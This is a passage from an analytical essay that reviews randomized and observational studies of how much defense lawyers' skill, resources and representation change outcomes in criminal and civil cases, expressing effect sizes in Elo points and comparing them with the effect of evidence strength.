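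The murder result is much shakier than the life-sentence result. Without the adjustments, the estimated fall in murder convictions is 5 percentage points and could easily be chance. With them it is 11 points, with a margin of error that runs from about zero to 22, and it is no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes the researchers tested. The life-sentence estimate barely changes with the adjustments and survives the correction. The defenders' homicide unit also had only about ten lawyers, so the study says more about that unit than about public defenders in general. (Anderson had worked for another unit of the same organization until 2004.)

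Much of the defenders' success probably came from bargaining. Their clients were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty to at least one charge than the appointed lawyers' clients, 28 percent of whom did so. Anderson and Heaton suggest that the defenders persuaded more clients to admit to a lesser charge, which spared them a murder conviction and a life sentence. Appointed lawyers went to trial more often but won few extra acquittals by doing so. Even so, in 89 cases where one defendant had a public defender and the other had an appointed lawyer, 25 of the defenders' clients were acquitted on every charge, compared with 16 of the appointed lawyers' clients. That comparison groups defendants by the lawyer they actually had, so it lacks the protection of random assignment.

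Anderson and Heaton then analyzed the same data as most earlier researchers had, comparing defendants by the type of lawyer they actually had and adjusting for recorded differences. Most of the estimated benefits shrank or disappeared. The reduction in life sentences fell from 16 percentage points to 5, and the reduction in time served fell from 2.6 years to 0.7. The effect on murder convictions disappeared.

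Anderson and Heaton think the way defendants sorted themselves after the first assignment hid the public defenders' advantage, and they show that the sorting wasn't random. Defendants facing weapons charges, for example, were less likely to stay with the defenders. But losing these clients should have made the defenders look better, if anything, so something missing from the records presumably hid their advantage. Anderson and Heaton mention the defendant's own aptitude, which might affect both his choice of lawyer and the quality of his case.

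The researchers interviewed judges and lawyers to find out why the defenders did better. The defenders worked in pairs, with investigators, and had their own budget for expert witnesses. Appointed lawyers had to ask a judge for money to hire experts, and they depended on judges for future appointments. The city paid them a flat $1,333 to prepare a case that ended before trial and $2,000 for one that went to trial, plus up to $400 for each further day in court. In federal murder cases where prosecutors could have sought the death penalty but didn't, the median defense took 436 hours to prepare. A Philadelphia lawyer who worked that long for $2,000 would have earned less than $5 an hour.

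### Federal courts and San Francisco co-defendants

Iyengar (2007) compared salaried defenders with appointed lawyers in the federal courts. Anderson and Heaton calculate from her figures that defenders' clients received sentences 16 percent shorter. Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026) accept this as a causal effect because the courts assigned cases randomly. *Make or Buy?* (Shem-Tov 2022) describes the method more cautiously, saying that Iyengar looked for places and years in which the type of lawyer was not visibly related to the defendant or the charge, then compared results within them. This is weaker evidence of random assignment than a clerk's log, since a court with few cases might pass such a test even if its assignments weren't random.

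Shem-Tov's own study uses a rule against conflicts of interest. When the San Francisco police arrest several people over the same incident, the public defenders' office normally represents only one of them, and the others get private lawyers from a rotating list. Shem-Tov compared 7,164 such defendants with their co-defendants, in cases that ended between 2006 and 2016. Co-defendants face the same police work and many of the same witnesses, so comparing them holds much more of the evidence constant than adjusting for the charge does.

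Public defenders reduced the chance of conviction by 3.9 percentage points, or 6 percent, and the chance of a prison sentence by 1.8 points, or 22 percent. Prison terms were about 10 percent shorter.

The weak point in Shem-Tov's comparison is that a lawyer from the defenders' office chooses which co-defendant to take, with about an hour to read the police reports and decide. The city's chief public defender told Shem-Tov that his office tried to take the person in the worst position, while people at the bar association, which runs the list of private lawyers, suspected it of picking the easier cases. Shem-Tov found no sign of either pattern in the defendants' age, race, record or charges. If the office did take the harder cases, the true effect is larger than the estimate.

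The San Francisco and Philadelphia studies estimate almost the same reduction in conviction for any charge. Shem-Tov's estimate for San Francisco is 3.9 points, and Anderson and Heaton's preferred estimate for Philadelphia is 3.7. Shem-Tov nevertheless contrasts the two results, reading the Philadelphia study as finding no effect on the probability of conviction. Anderson and Heaton couldn't distinguish their estimate from zero because their sample was smaller and so many of their defendants changed lawyers.

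The San Francisco data also show that ordinary comparisons can either overstate or understate the effect of having a public defender. When Shem-Tov compared all the city's poor defendants and adjusted for recorded differences, public defenders seemed to shorten prison terms by about 18 percent, nearly twice the effect among co-defendants, but to reduce convictions by only 1.6 percentage points, less than half the effect among co-defendants. Some of the discrepancy may reflect real differences rather than bias, since most defendants are arrested alone and lawyers may matter differently in their cases.

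### How large the effects are

The table gives the main estimates in Elo points, with a win meaning that the defendant avoided the outcome. Shem-Tov reports an average conviction rate of 60.9 percent across both types of lawyer, so a 3.9-percentage-point effect means roughly 63 percent with an appointed lawyer and 59 percent with a defender. The Philadelphia conversions use as their baseline the rates for defendants first assigned to appointed lawyers.

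| Court and outcome | Appointed lawyer | Public defender | Defender's advantage (Elo points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, any conviction | 63% | 59% | 28 |
| San Francisco, prison sentence | 9% | 7% | 43 |
| Philadelphia, any conviction | 80% | 76% | 38 (could be zero) |
| Philadelphia, murder conviction | 56.5% | 45.5% | 77 |
| Philadelphia, life sentence | 26% | 10% | 200 |

The estimated effect on convictions in San Francisco is small but fairly precise, with a plausible range of about 15 to 42 points. An advocate with a 28-point lead would win 54 percent of evenly balanced cases. The estimated effect in Philadelphia murder cases is nearly three times as large, but its plausible range is from almost zero to more than 150 points.

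Most of these cases ended without a judge or jury choosing between two arguments, so the 200 points for life sentences shouldn't be read as a gap in courtroom skill, even though they would be a large lead between two chess players. A lawyer who persuades a client to accept a 15-year deal has avoided a life sentence without winning a debate, although the terms of the deal depend partly on what both sides expect to happen at trial.

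These differences reflect effort and resources as well as skill. The effect on sentence length was 31 percent in Philadelphia, where appointed lawyers received low flat fees, and 16 percent in the federal courts, which paid them by the hour. It was 10 percent in San Francisco, where state guidelines call for paying them about as much as defenders. We would expect this order if pay and effort mattered most. But the crimes also differ, and Anderson and Heaton point out that lawyers may matter more in murder cases.

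San Francisco's defenders also kept an advantage despite similar pay, so something besides money must contribute to it. The typical appointed lawyer had 22 years of experience and the typical defender 6, but the defenders had gone to higher-ranked law schools and handled far more of the cases in the data. When Shem-Tov adjusted for the lawyers' backgrounds, the effect on convictions nearly disappeared, while the effect on prison terms hardly changed. The adjusted estimates are too imprecise to support firm conclusions. Defenders also belong to an office that trains them and shares lessons from earlier cases, and it is hard to say whether that counts as skill or as a resource.

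Earlier researchers, including Iyengar, mostly thought that appointed lawyers did worse because weaker lawyers take appointments. Agan and colleagues' results make that explanation less convincing, at least in Bexar County, where the same lawyers did worse when the county appointed them than when clients hired them. Higher fees might therefore be enough to improve appointed lawyers' results there, without changing who is on the appointment list.

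All three studies compare public defenders with appointed lawyers. None randomly assigns retained lawyers, because clients choose the lawyers they hire. The evidence is therefore weaker on how much a defendant who can afford a lawyer would gain by hiring one. The Bexar County study probably provides the best of this evidence.

### Guilt, which none of the studies observes

None of these studies measures whether defendants were guilty, so they can't show whether the roughly 4 convictions per 100 clients that San Francisco's defenders prevented would have been correct. Pleas are ambiguous for the same reason. A Philadelphia defender who persuades a guilty client to plead to manslaughter may save him decades in prison, but the same advice leads to a wrongful conviction if the client is innocent.

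Anderson and Heaton call the effect of the lawyer "noise," because punishment should depend on the offender and the crime, not on who argued the case. Two identical defendants shouldn't get different results, but the difference alone doesn't show which result was wrong.

Because assignment was random, the two groups of Philadelphia defendants should contain about the same share of actual murderers. If courts convict 56.5 percent of one group and 45.5 percent of the other, at most one of those figures can match that share. If the true share is 50 percent, then at least 6.5 percent of the first group are innocent of murder but convicted of it, and at least 4.5 percent of the second are murderers who escaped a murder conviction. Whatever the true share is, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 11 percentage points.

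The same reasoning gives a minimum of about 4 points for San Francisco, which is smaller but more reliable because the underlying estimate is much more precise. The actual error rates could be far higher, since the difference between the two types of lawyer excludes mistakes that neither prevents.

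## Measuring differences between individual lawyers, and between a lawyer and none

Comparing public defenders with appointed lawyers measures the average difference between the two groups. But each defendant gets one lawyer, and lawyers within a group may differ from each other more than the two groups do. Researchers can measure these individual differences where a court or a defenders' office assigns cases by rota, because lawyers then can't pick the easy ones.

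### Scoring lawyers whose cases come by rota

If every lawyer draws from the same pool of cases, differences in their average results come only from the lawyers and from luck. Mikdash and colleagues used this principle to score court-appointed lawyers in Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin. Private lawyers sign up for appointments there, and the county works through the list alphabetically. A lawyer's score is how much he or she raises the chance that a misdemeanor charge ends in a dismissal or an acquittal.

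The researchers first estimated each charge's chance of dismissal from the type of offense, the defendant's age, sex and record, and the court and month. The court matters because some courts handle defendants with mental illness, whose cases go to lawyers qualified to take them. The researchers then subtracted this estimate from the actual result (1 for a dismissal, 0 for anything else), which left the part that the lawyer might have caused. To score each lawyer, they averaged these differences over all of the lawyer's charges except those from the month they were examining. If they had included that month, a lucky dismissal would have raised the lawyer's score and then appeared to confirm it.

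Luck also distorts the averages of lawyers with few cases. Take a perfectly average lawyer with 30 charges, each with a 53 percent chance of dismissal. About one time in three, chance alone will put his dismissal rate more than 9 percentage points above or below 53. Mikdash and colleagues therefore give each lawyer credit for only part of his lead or deficit:

share credited = V / (V + W/n)

Here V is the variance between lawyers, W is the variance among one lawyer's results, and n is the number of charges. Suppose lawyers' true dismissal rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A lawyer who beats expectations by 10 points over 30 charges gets credit for 1 point, while one who does so over 400 charges gets credit for 6. The corrected scores probably understate how much lawyers differ.

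Comparing lawyers' results would be misleading if good lawyers got easier cases. Mikdash and colleagues found that the charge and the defendant's characteristics didn't predict the lawyer's score. They also left out cases in which the rota might not have been followed, including those where a judge had overridden the list and those of defendants with Hispanic surnames, who might have asked for a Spanish-speaking lawyer. That left 20,895 charges and 180 lawyers. The court records don't describe the evidence, so nobody can check directly that it was equally strong for good and bad lawyers, but assignment from an alphabetical list doesn't depend on the strength of the evidence.

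Prosecutors or courts dismissed 53 percent of the charges. A lawyer one standard deviation better than average raised the dismissal rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 17 Elo points. Moving from a lawyer at the 10th percentile to one at the 90th raised it by 6 percentage points, or about 42 Elo points, which is enough to win 56 percent of evenly balanced cases. San Francisco's public defenders and appointed lawyers differed by somewhat less on convictions, at 28 Elo points. Some of the difference between individual lawyers may be effort, because a lawyer who works harder also gets a higher score.

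It's less clear that the scores measure one general ability. When Mikdash and colleagues scored the lawyers separately for Black and White clients, a lawyer one standard deviation above average added 4 percentage points for Black clients and 2 for White clients. Lawyers who did well for one group were hardly better than average for the other. A lawyer who added 10 points for Black clients added only 0.6 for White clients. Different clients may need different skills, or splitting the data may have left too few cases per lawyer to measure either score well. If the skills are that separate, a single rating per lawyer is a poor guide to how well the lawyer would do for a given client.

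The researchers link this racial difference to legal ambiguity. The top tenth of lawyers gave Black defendants a much larger extra benefit on charges that are hard to prove, such as those that require proof of intent, than on charges like driving without a valid license. The extra benefit came from dismissals before trial, which suggests that these lawyers were better at dealing with prosecutors than at persuading judges or juries. Both results concern the gap between Black and White clients, so they don't show that good lawyers in general matter only in ambiguous cases.

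### Experience, law school and keeping the same lawyer

Abrams and Yoon (2007), in *The Luck of the Draw*, made a similar comparison among public defenders in Las Vegas. The office assigned lawyers to hearing dates months in advance, before anyone knew which cases would be heard on those dates, and the same lawyer normally kept a case to the end. They studied 11,866 felony cases from 2003 to 2005, handled by 76 lawyers. Courts incarcerated 39 percent of the defendants overall, and the rate was 14 percentage points lower for clients of a lawyer at the 90th percentile than for clients of one at the 10th.

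Fourteen percentage points is about 100 Elo points, more than twice the gap in Austin. But Abrams and Yoon don't correct this spread for luck. They convincingly rejected the hypothesis that all the lawyers were equally good, but their test doesn't measure how much of the 14 points is real. With about 156 cases per lawyer, luck would put roughly 10 points between the 10th and 90th percentiles even if all the lawyers were identical. Independent sources of variation add as squares, so removing the luck leaves a gap of about 10 points (14² − 10² is 96), or roughly 70 Elo points. This correction is rough because it treats the lawyers' caseloads as equal.

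The paper's figures for sentence length are harder to use because they are inconsistent. The gap between the same two percentiles is 1.2 months in the introduction but 5.8 months in the results section, which would be 82 percent of the average sentence.

Experience explained a small part of the differences. Clients of a defender with ten more years in the office got sentences 17 percent shorter on average, but their chance of incarceration was only 1.7 percentage points lower, a difference of about 12 Elo points. They were also less likely to plead guilty to the original charge, so some of the advantage probably came from bargaining. Abrams and Yoon caution that the comparison could overstate or understate the effect of experience, depending on whether the better or the worse lawyers tend to leave the office. They found no significant effect of law school rank.

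In Austin the better lawyers were *less* experienced and less likely to have attended a top-20 law school. The two results on experience may not conflict, because Abrams and Yoon counted years in one office, where a lawyer gets to know the local judges and prosecutors, while the Austin study counted from graduation. The average Austin lawyer had 21 years of experience, and a very good lawyer with that much experience may have stopped taking misdemeanor appointments. Law school rank could be misleading for a similar reason, since an office that hires someone from a low-ranked school has presumably seen some other strength in that person.

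Race, experience and law school together explained only 8 percent of the variation in the Austin lawyers' scores, so a client can't learn much from a résumé.

Many reformers believe it also matters whether one lawyer stays with the client. Abrams and Goonetilleke (2025), in *Assembly-Line Public Defense*, tested a limited version of this idea in Philadelphia. The city's public defenders used to pass felony cases from one lawyer to another, and when a court postponed a trial, whichever defender was working in the courtroom on the new date took over. In 2015 and 2016 the office changed this, one or two courtrooms at a time, so that the lawyer first assigned to the trial kept the case. More than 85 percent of the cases had at least one postponement. The researchers compared courtrooms that had switched with those that hadn't, using clients of private lawyers as a further control.

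The change didn't help defendants. Convictions rose by 2.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.6, so the true effect could easily be zero. The article says the change might have reduced convictions by as much as six points, but the figures in its table allow anything from a reduction of about half a point to an increase of nearly six. Prosecutors also became less likely to change the original charge, and such changes are usually reductions. Abrams and Goonetilleke suggest that a new lawyer may notice an option the last one missed. But different defenders handled the early hearings both before and after the change, so the study can't show what happens when one lawyer keeps a case from start to finish.

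### A lawyer against none

All the defendants in these studies had a lawyer. In American civil courts many people don't, usually because they can't afford one, and most of them face an opponent who has one. A survey from the early 1990s estimated that 98 percent of landlords in New York City's Housing Court had lawyers, compared with 12 percent of tenants.

Selection is a problem here too, because legal aid offices may prefer stronger cases. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, reviewed dozens of studies of civil representation and considered only two trustworthy, both randomized trials.

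One of the two was in Manhattan. In 1993 and 1994, Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues (2001), in *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants*, recruited people waiting in line at the Housing Court because their landlords had sued them for unpaid rent. A legal aid lawyer confirmed that each tenant was poor, faced eviction and could benefit from help. The lawyer then opened a numbered envelope that assigned the tenant to the program or to the control group. Each group had 134 tenants. Volunteers from 17 law firms represented the tenants in the program. Few of the volunteers knew housing law, but they received basic training and close support from legal aid staff.

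The court entered judgment against 32 percent of the tenants assigned to the program and 52 percent of the controls. Assignment to the program was worth about 145 Elo points. Only 56 percent of the program group got a lawyer, because the program had at first planned to give some tenants just advice or a paralegal's help and never delivered its services consistently.

In the trial's best-known result, 22 percent of represented tenants lost, compared with 51 percent of unrepresented ones. Those figures appear to compare tenants by whether they actually had a lawyer, so it is safer to use Anderson and Heaton's method of scaling up the difference between the assigned groups. The program raised the chance of having a lawyer by 52 percentage points, so a 20-point difference in judgments implies an effect of about 38 points for the tenants who got a lawyer because of it. That estimate may be too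 high, since some of the others in the program probably got helpful advice.

Seron and colleagues describe the benefit as "independent of the merits of the case." Random assignment means that the represented tenants didn't start with better cases, but the trial can't show whether lawyers helped good and bad cases equally. The lawyers may have won mainly for tenants who had a valid defense and didn't know how to use it, or they may have won just as often for tenants who simply owed the rent.

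Two trials in Massachusetts got very different results. *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) studied evictions in a district court, where a legal aid office offered randomly chosen tenants full representation by a staff lawyer. About two-thirds of them kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the tenants who received no such offer, a difference of roughly 240 Elo points. A summary by J-PAL, a research center that promotes randomized trials, titled *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance in a District Court*, gives the sample as 129 cases. The margin of error is therefore around 17 percentage points either way, and even the low end would be a large effect.

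The companion trial, reported in *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012), took place in a housing court. Legal aid lawyers again offered full representation to some tenants, chosen at random, while the others were referred to a "lawyer for the day" program. The trial found no statistically significant evidence that full representation was better. According to J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States*, it had 184 cases, enough to reveal a gap anywhere near as large as the one in the district court. A few hours with a lawyer may have given tenants most of what they needed, or the housing court may have been easier than the district court on people without a lawyer.

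Greiner and Pattanayak's own trial is the clearest case of a lawyer making little difference. The Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, an office that law students run under supervision, had more requests for help with unemployment benefit appeals than it could handle. From 2008 to 2010 it let the researchers decide at random which of 207 callers would get an offer of representation. The offers had no significant effect on whether claimants won, but they delayed the decision by about two weeks. The delay probably hurt the roughly one-third of clients whom the state had wrongly turned down at first, since they waited longer for their money.

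Greiner and Pattanayak say a small benefit is still possible but a large one is unlikely. The trial measured the effect of an offer of help from the Bureau, and some people who received no offer found help elsewhere. Callers who sought out a student legal clinic may also have been unusually capable of arguing for themselves. But the hearing itself is a good explanation for why any benefit would be small. An administrative judge starts with the documents already on file, questions each witness before anyone else does, and doesn't apply the usual ban on hearsay. Duke University's commentary argued from the design of judge-led systems that they depend less on lawyers. This trial provides some empirical evidence for that view, though the hearing it studied mixes judge-led and adversarial traditions.

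### Legal argument or procedure

In the Manhattan trial, 28 percent of the controls failed to appear or otherwise defaulted, compared with 16 percent of the tenants assigned to the program. If every default led to a judgment against the tenant, up to 12 points of the 20-point gap in judgments between the groups could come from getting tenants to court and preventing other defaults, which doesn't require exceptional legal skill. The volunteers' lack of experience in housing law also suggests that such skill wasn't necessary, though the legal aid staff supporting them had plenty of experience.

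Other results suggest that the lawyers did more than get tenants to show up. Tenants in the program were more likely to get an agreement that the landlord would make repairs or reduce the rent, and a tenant who doesn't know that these remedies exist is unlikely to ask for them. Tenants in the program also filed fewer motions after judgment, 13 percent compared with 29 percent. Such motions often ask the court to undo an unfair agreement or delay an eviction, so the lawyers seem to have resolved more problems the first time.

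The sociologist Rebecca Sandefur weighed these explanations in a 2015 synthesis of research on lawyers in civil cases. She concluded that knowledge of substantive law explains surprisingly little of lawyers' advantage over people without lawyers, and that lawyers help most by handling procedures that are simple for them and by getting courts to follow their own rules. Her conclusion fits the Manhattan results fairly well. It also suggests that judges are often better informed when a tenant has a lawyer, because a tenant who defaults never gets to present a defense.

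A better result in court doesn't always prevent an eviction. New York City later phased in free lawyers for poor tenants, and the economists Janet Currie and Michael Cassidy studied the results. Princeton University (2022) reports that the program cut money judgments by 85 percent. The drop in evictions carried out wasn't statistically significant in the full sample, but it was in areas with more noncitizens and non-White residents.

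### Why qualified lawyers differ less

The estimates vary widely. Each win rate below is the share of people who avoided the bad outcome, and the Austin and Las Vegas rates are centered on the local average.

| Comparison | Lower win rate | Higher win rate | Gap (Elo points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, average lawyer and one a standard deviation better | 53% | 55% | 17 |
| Austin, 10th and 90th percentile lawyers | 50% | 56% | 42 |
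| Las Vegas, 10th and 90th percentile lawyers, roughly corrected for luck | 56% | 66% | about 70 |
| Manhattan, control group and tenants assigned to the program | 48% | 68% | 145 |
| Massachusetts district court, no offer and offer of full representation | 33% | 67% | about 240 |

These estimates come from different courts and count different outcomes as a win, so the ratios between them don't mean much. But the pattern makes sense if basic tasks account for most of a lawyer's value. Almost any lawyer will meet the deadlines, appear on the right day, raise the standard defenses and recognize a terrible settlement. Someone without a lawyer may fail at any of these, and one failure can lose the case. Two qualified lawyers will both get these tasks right most of the time, so they differ mainly on harder, less certain work. This resembles the flat top in Engels and colleagues' model of skill.

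The unemployment trial also fits, because when the judge asks the questions and gathers the documents, much of the basic work gets done whether or not the claimant has a lawyer, leaving less for a lawyer to add. In the Manhattan trial, the court assigned the tenants' cases to judges known for helping people without lawyers, but lawyers still made a large difference. A helpful judge doesn't seem to be enough if the tenant never turns up or doesn't know what to ask for.

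The rotas also leave out lawyers at both extremes. Travis County requires experience in criminal law before it puts a lawyer on the list, and the Las Vegas office trains its defenders on misdemeanors before giving them felonies. The most sought-after private lawyers rarely take court appointments. The spread across the whole profession is therefore probably wider than 42 or 70 points. Clarence Gideon went from no lawyer to one of the best in his circuit, a bigger change than any of these studies measured.

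## Checking lawyer skill against the strength of the evidence

The studies of randomly assigned lawyers can estimate the effect of a better lawyer, but they can't compare it with the effect of stronger evidence because they don't measure the evidence. To make that comparison, researchers have to measure both in the same trials. They usually ask the judge, the lawyers, the jurors or a trained observer in the courtroom to rate the strength of the evidence and each lawyer's ability, often from 1 to 7, and then check which ratings predict the verdict.

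### Two ways the ratings mislead

People who know which side won tend to think that side argued better. A juror who has just voted to acquit is unlikely to say the defense lawyer did a bad job.

A rating of a lawyer's skill made before the verdict can also be influenced by the strength of the case. In an experiment reported in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, pairs of people discussed a series of choices after receiving evidence of different strength. Participants were more confident when they held the strong evidence (averaging 70 on the confidence scale, compared with 57), and they persuaded their partners 61 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent when they held the weak evidence. An onlooker could easily have mistaken the more confident participants for better persuaders. In a courtroom, the same mistake would make lawyer skill look more important than it is.

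Ratings of the evidence have the opposite problem. They make skill look less important than it is, because good lawyering changes how strong the evidence looks. If the judge at Clarence Gideon's second trial had rated the evidence at the end, he would have rated Henry Cook's testimony as it stood after Fred Turner's cross-examination. A researcher who held that rating fixed would be comparing Turner with a less skilled lawyer who had left the prosecution's evidence looking just as weak. The researcher would then attribute most of what Turner achieved to the weakness of the prosecution's case.

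### Asking the judge for a second verdict

For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 American judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal trials from the 1950s if there had been no jury. Judge and jury agreed in 78 percent of the trials, if each hung jury counts as half a conviction and half an acquittal.

When the judge and jury disagreed, Kalven and Zeisel worked out why from the judge's written explanation. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) reports that different views of the evidence accounted for 54 percent of the disagreements, and the jury's feelings about the defendant or the law for another 40 percent. The remaining 6 percent were due to either unequal lawyers or facts that only the judge knew. Even if all of that 6 percent were due to the lawyers, it would amount to less than 2 percent of all trials.

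This is much weaker evidence about lawyers than it first appears, because Kalven and Zeisel looked for lawyers' influence only in cases where the judge and jury disagreed. Both heard the same lawyers, so a lawyer who persuaded both produced an agreement. If the judge at Gideon's second trial had agreed with the acquittal, the case would have counted as one in which Turner made no difference. The 6 percent figure does limit how much influence can be attributed to skills that work on jurors but not on an experienced judge, such as charm or theatrics. But even that limit depends on judges' unchecked guesses about what happened in the jury room.

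*Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison with newer trials. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) had collected questionnaires from felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC, in 2000 and 2001. Public defenders represented half the defendants, appointed lawyers 29 percent and private lawyers 19 percent. For 318 of the trials, the data included both the jury's result and the verdict the judge would have given. Judges and juries agreed 75 percent of the time, and the difference from the earlier figure could be due to chance.

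| Outcome | 1950s trials | 2000–2001 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |

Juries were more lenient than judges in both periods. Eisenberg and colleagues think the main reason is that juries demand stronger proof, since the complexity of the evidence or the law explained little of the disagreement. The newer juries convicted 68 percent of the time and the judges would have convicted 81 percent of the time, a difference of about 120 Elo points. That is more than the roughly 70 points between good and bad public defenders in Las Vegas. The judges might have been more careful, though, if a defendant's freedom had depended on their verdicts. Judges and juries agreed in close to 90 percent of cases in Los Angeles and Phoenix but only about 65 percent in the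 Bronx and Washington, and the Phoenix juries weren't more lenient than the judges.

### How much the evidence is worth

The NCSC questionnaires also asked judges and jurors to rate the evidence against the defendant from 1 to 7. Judges gave their ratings while the jury was deliberating, and jurors gave theirs after the verdict. The percentages below come from Eisenberg and colleagues' counts, which group ratings of 1 and 2 as weak, 3 to 5 as medium, and 6 and 7 as strong.

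| Evidence of guilt | Juries that convicted, by the judge's rating | Juries that convicted, by the jurors' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 46% | 17% |
| Medium | 61% | 61% |
| Strong | 87% | 98% |

Going from weak to strong evidence is worth about 350 Elo points to the prosecution when judges rate the evidence and about 940 when jurors rate it. Some of this difference is real, because jurors vote on their own view of the evidence rather than the judge's. But some probably comes from jurors who adjusted their view to match the verdict they had just delivered.

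The lower figure is the safer one, and it is still about five times the gap between lawyers at the 10th and 90th percentiles in Las Vegas, and about eight times the same gap in Austin. These comparisons are rough, because the lawyer studies measured incarceration and dismissals, not jury verdicts. The judges' ratings are also noisy. In 7 of the 26 trials where the judge called the evidence weak, the same judge would have convicted, which suggests that some judges misread the scale. Such errors make evidence look less important than it is.

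On the other hand, the 350 points include the effect of whatever the lawyers did to make the evidence look weak or strong, which could be large. Juries convicted about half the time when the judge rated the evidence at 4, but nearly 80 percent of the time at 5. A cross-examination that lowered the rating from 5 to 4 would be worth about 240 Elo points to the defense, and an analysis that adjusts for the rating would attribute all of them to the evidence.

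### Skilled prosecutors and skilled defenders

The judges, lawyers and jurors in the NCSC trials also rated the lawyers' skill. An analysis published in 2010 used these trials to test whether skill, defined as rhetorical ability, tactics and knowledge of the law, affects the outcome after controlling for the strength of the case. The defense lawyer's skill had no statistically significant effect on the verdict or the sentence, but juries were more likely to convict when the prosecutor was highly skilled. Its conclusion was that people who worry about unequal skill among defense lawyers should worry about unequal skill among prosecutors instead.

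The finding about prosecutors has some support elsewhere. Wood (2014), in *Decision-making in Civil Litigation*, cites a study of real juries by Dennis Devine and colleagues (2009), in which more competent prosecutors won more convictions after adjustment for the strength of the evidence. A plausible reason is that the prosecution has to prove every element of the crime, so a disorganized prosecutor can lose a good case, while a defense lawyer can sometimes do very little and still win. However, biased ratings of prosecutors' skill would produce the same result. A strong case makes the prosecutor look good, and if the evidence ratings are noisy, adjusting for them won't fully remove that bias.

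The same bias should have made defense skill look important too, so it's a little surprising that it didn't. Defense lawyers may really matter less in front of a jury, but there are several other explanations, and the simplest is that the sample was too small. In 300 trials with a conviction rate of 68 percent, if half the defendants had a better lawyer and half a worse one, chance alone could move the difference between the two groups' conviction rates by about 11 percentage points either way. San Francisco's public defenders reduced convictions by about 4 points compared with appointed lawyers, and a study of 300 trials would usually miss an effect of that size.

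Errors in the ratings make this worse. If half of the variation in the skill ratings reflects the raters' moods and tastes, the estimated effect of skill will be about half its true size. Estimates also become less precise if good prosecutors tend to face good defense lawyers, as they might in serious cases. With a correlation of 0.7 between the two lawyers' ratings, the margin of error would grow by about 40 percent, because few trials would have a good lawyer on only one side. The way cases are selected for trial can also hide an effect of skill.

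All of this applies to prosecutors too, and their effect was still detectable. But a significant result for one side and an insignificant one for the other don't show that the two effects differ. If prosecutors' skill had an effect of 60 points and defenders' skill an effect of 40, a study with a sample this size might easily detect only the first.

The 2010 result therefore doesn't contradict the random-assignment studies. Much of what good defense lawyers achieved in Philadelphia and Austin seems to have come from plea deals and dismissals before trial, which the NCSC data leave out because they cover only cases that went to a jury. The random-assignment studies are the better guide for a defendant who wants to know whether a better lawyer would help. The 2010 analysis is evidence against the popular belief that a brilliant defense lawyer can routinely talk a jury out of convicting. An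 effect that large should have been visible even in 300 trials, unless the ratings of the evidence already reflected it.

### When the evidence leaves room

An average effect of skill could also hide a large effect in some trials and none in others. Kalven and Zeisel proposed something similar about jurors' sympathies. Under their *liberation hypothesis*, strong evidence settles the verdict, but doubtful evidence "liberates" jurors to follow their feelings about the defendant or the law. In their account, jurors believe they are resolving a doubt about the facts and don't realize that their sympathies determine which way they resolve it.

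Reskin and Visher (1986), in *The Impacts of Evidence and Extralegal Factors in Jurors' Decisions*, tested this on 38 sexual assault trials in Indianapolis between 1978 and 1980. Courtroom observers recorded four kinds of evidence that are hard to dispute: a recovered weapon, an injury to the victim, an eyewitness, and other physical evidence. The researchers called a case strong if the prosecution had at least two of the four and weak otherwise, so they did not have to ask anyone for an opinion of the case. They then interviewed 331 of the jurors about the defendant, the victim, and whether, before deliberations began, they had believed the defendant was guilty.

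Juries convicted in 91 percent of the strong cases and 53 percent of the weak ones. That is a difference of about 380 Elo points, close to the figure from the NCSC judges' ratings even though the method was completely different. Five factors other than the evidence, such as whether the defendant had a job and whether the juror thought the victim had bad moral character, explained 42 percent of the variation in jurors' opinions in the weak cases and only 6 percent in the strong ones. Jurors who mentioned that the defendant was employed rated his guilt almost a point lower on a four-point scale in weak cases, but his job made no difference in strong ones.

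Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because the same number of Elo points changes the chance of conviction less in a one-sided case. Losing 70 points would lower the prosecution's chance from 53 to 43 percent in a weak case, but only from 91 to 87 percent in a strong one. Outside influences should therefore look less than half as large in strong cases even if Kalven and Zeisel's liberation hypothesis is false. The effects of the defendant's job and the victim's supposed character shrank far more than that, which supports the hypothesis, but the effect of thinking the victim had been careless didn't shrink at all.

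The weak-case results also come from only 15 trials. There were 128 jurors, but everyone in a trial saw the same defendant. If two or three of the employed defendants also had unusually good defenses, the apparent effect of having a job could be mostly coincidence. Reskin and Visher acknowledge that, because the interviews took place after the verdicts, some jurors may have decided first that the defendant was innocent and then found fault with the victim.

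Devine and colleagues tested the hypothesis on a wider range of crimes. *The Liberating Properties of Weaker Evidence*, an article for teachers of trial advocacy, describes their study, which surveyed jurors, judges and lawyers from nearly 200 criminal trials. Guilty verdicts were more common when the charge was more serious, when the judge reported a lot of publicity before the trial, and when the case was more complex. Several of these outside influences correlated strongly with the verdict when the prosecution's evidence was moderately strong. Farrell and Givelber add that the defendant's race and attractiveness had no measurable effect at any level of evidence.

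The NCSC trials fit the hypothesis in one respect. Judge and jury disagreed in 30 percent of the trials where the judge called the evidence medium, compared with 19 percent where it was weak and 14 percent where it was strong. But two people who make random errors will also disagree most often about close cases. Farrell and Givelber used these trials to study what drove the disagreements, and their results were more complicated than Kalven and Zeisel's. Factors outside the law influenced the judges as well as the juries, so the judge's verdict isn't a pure measure of what the law requires.

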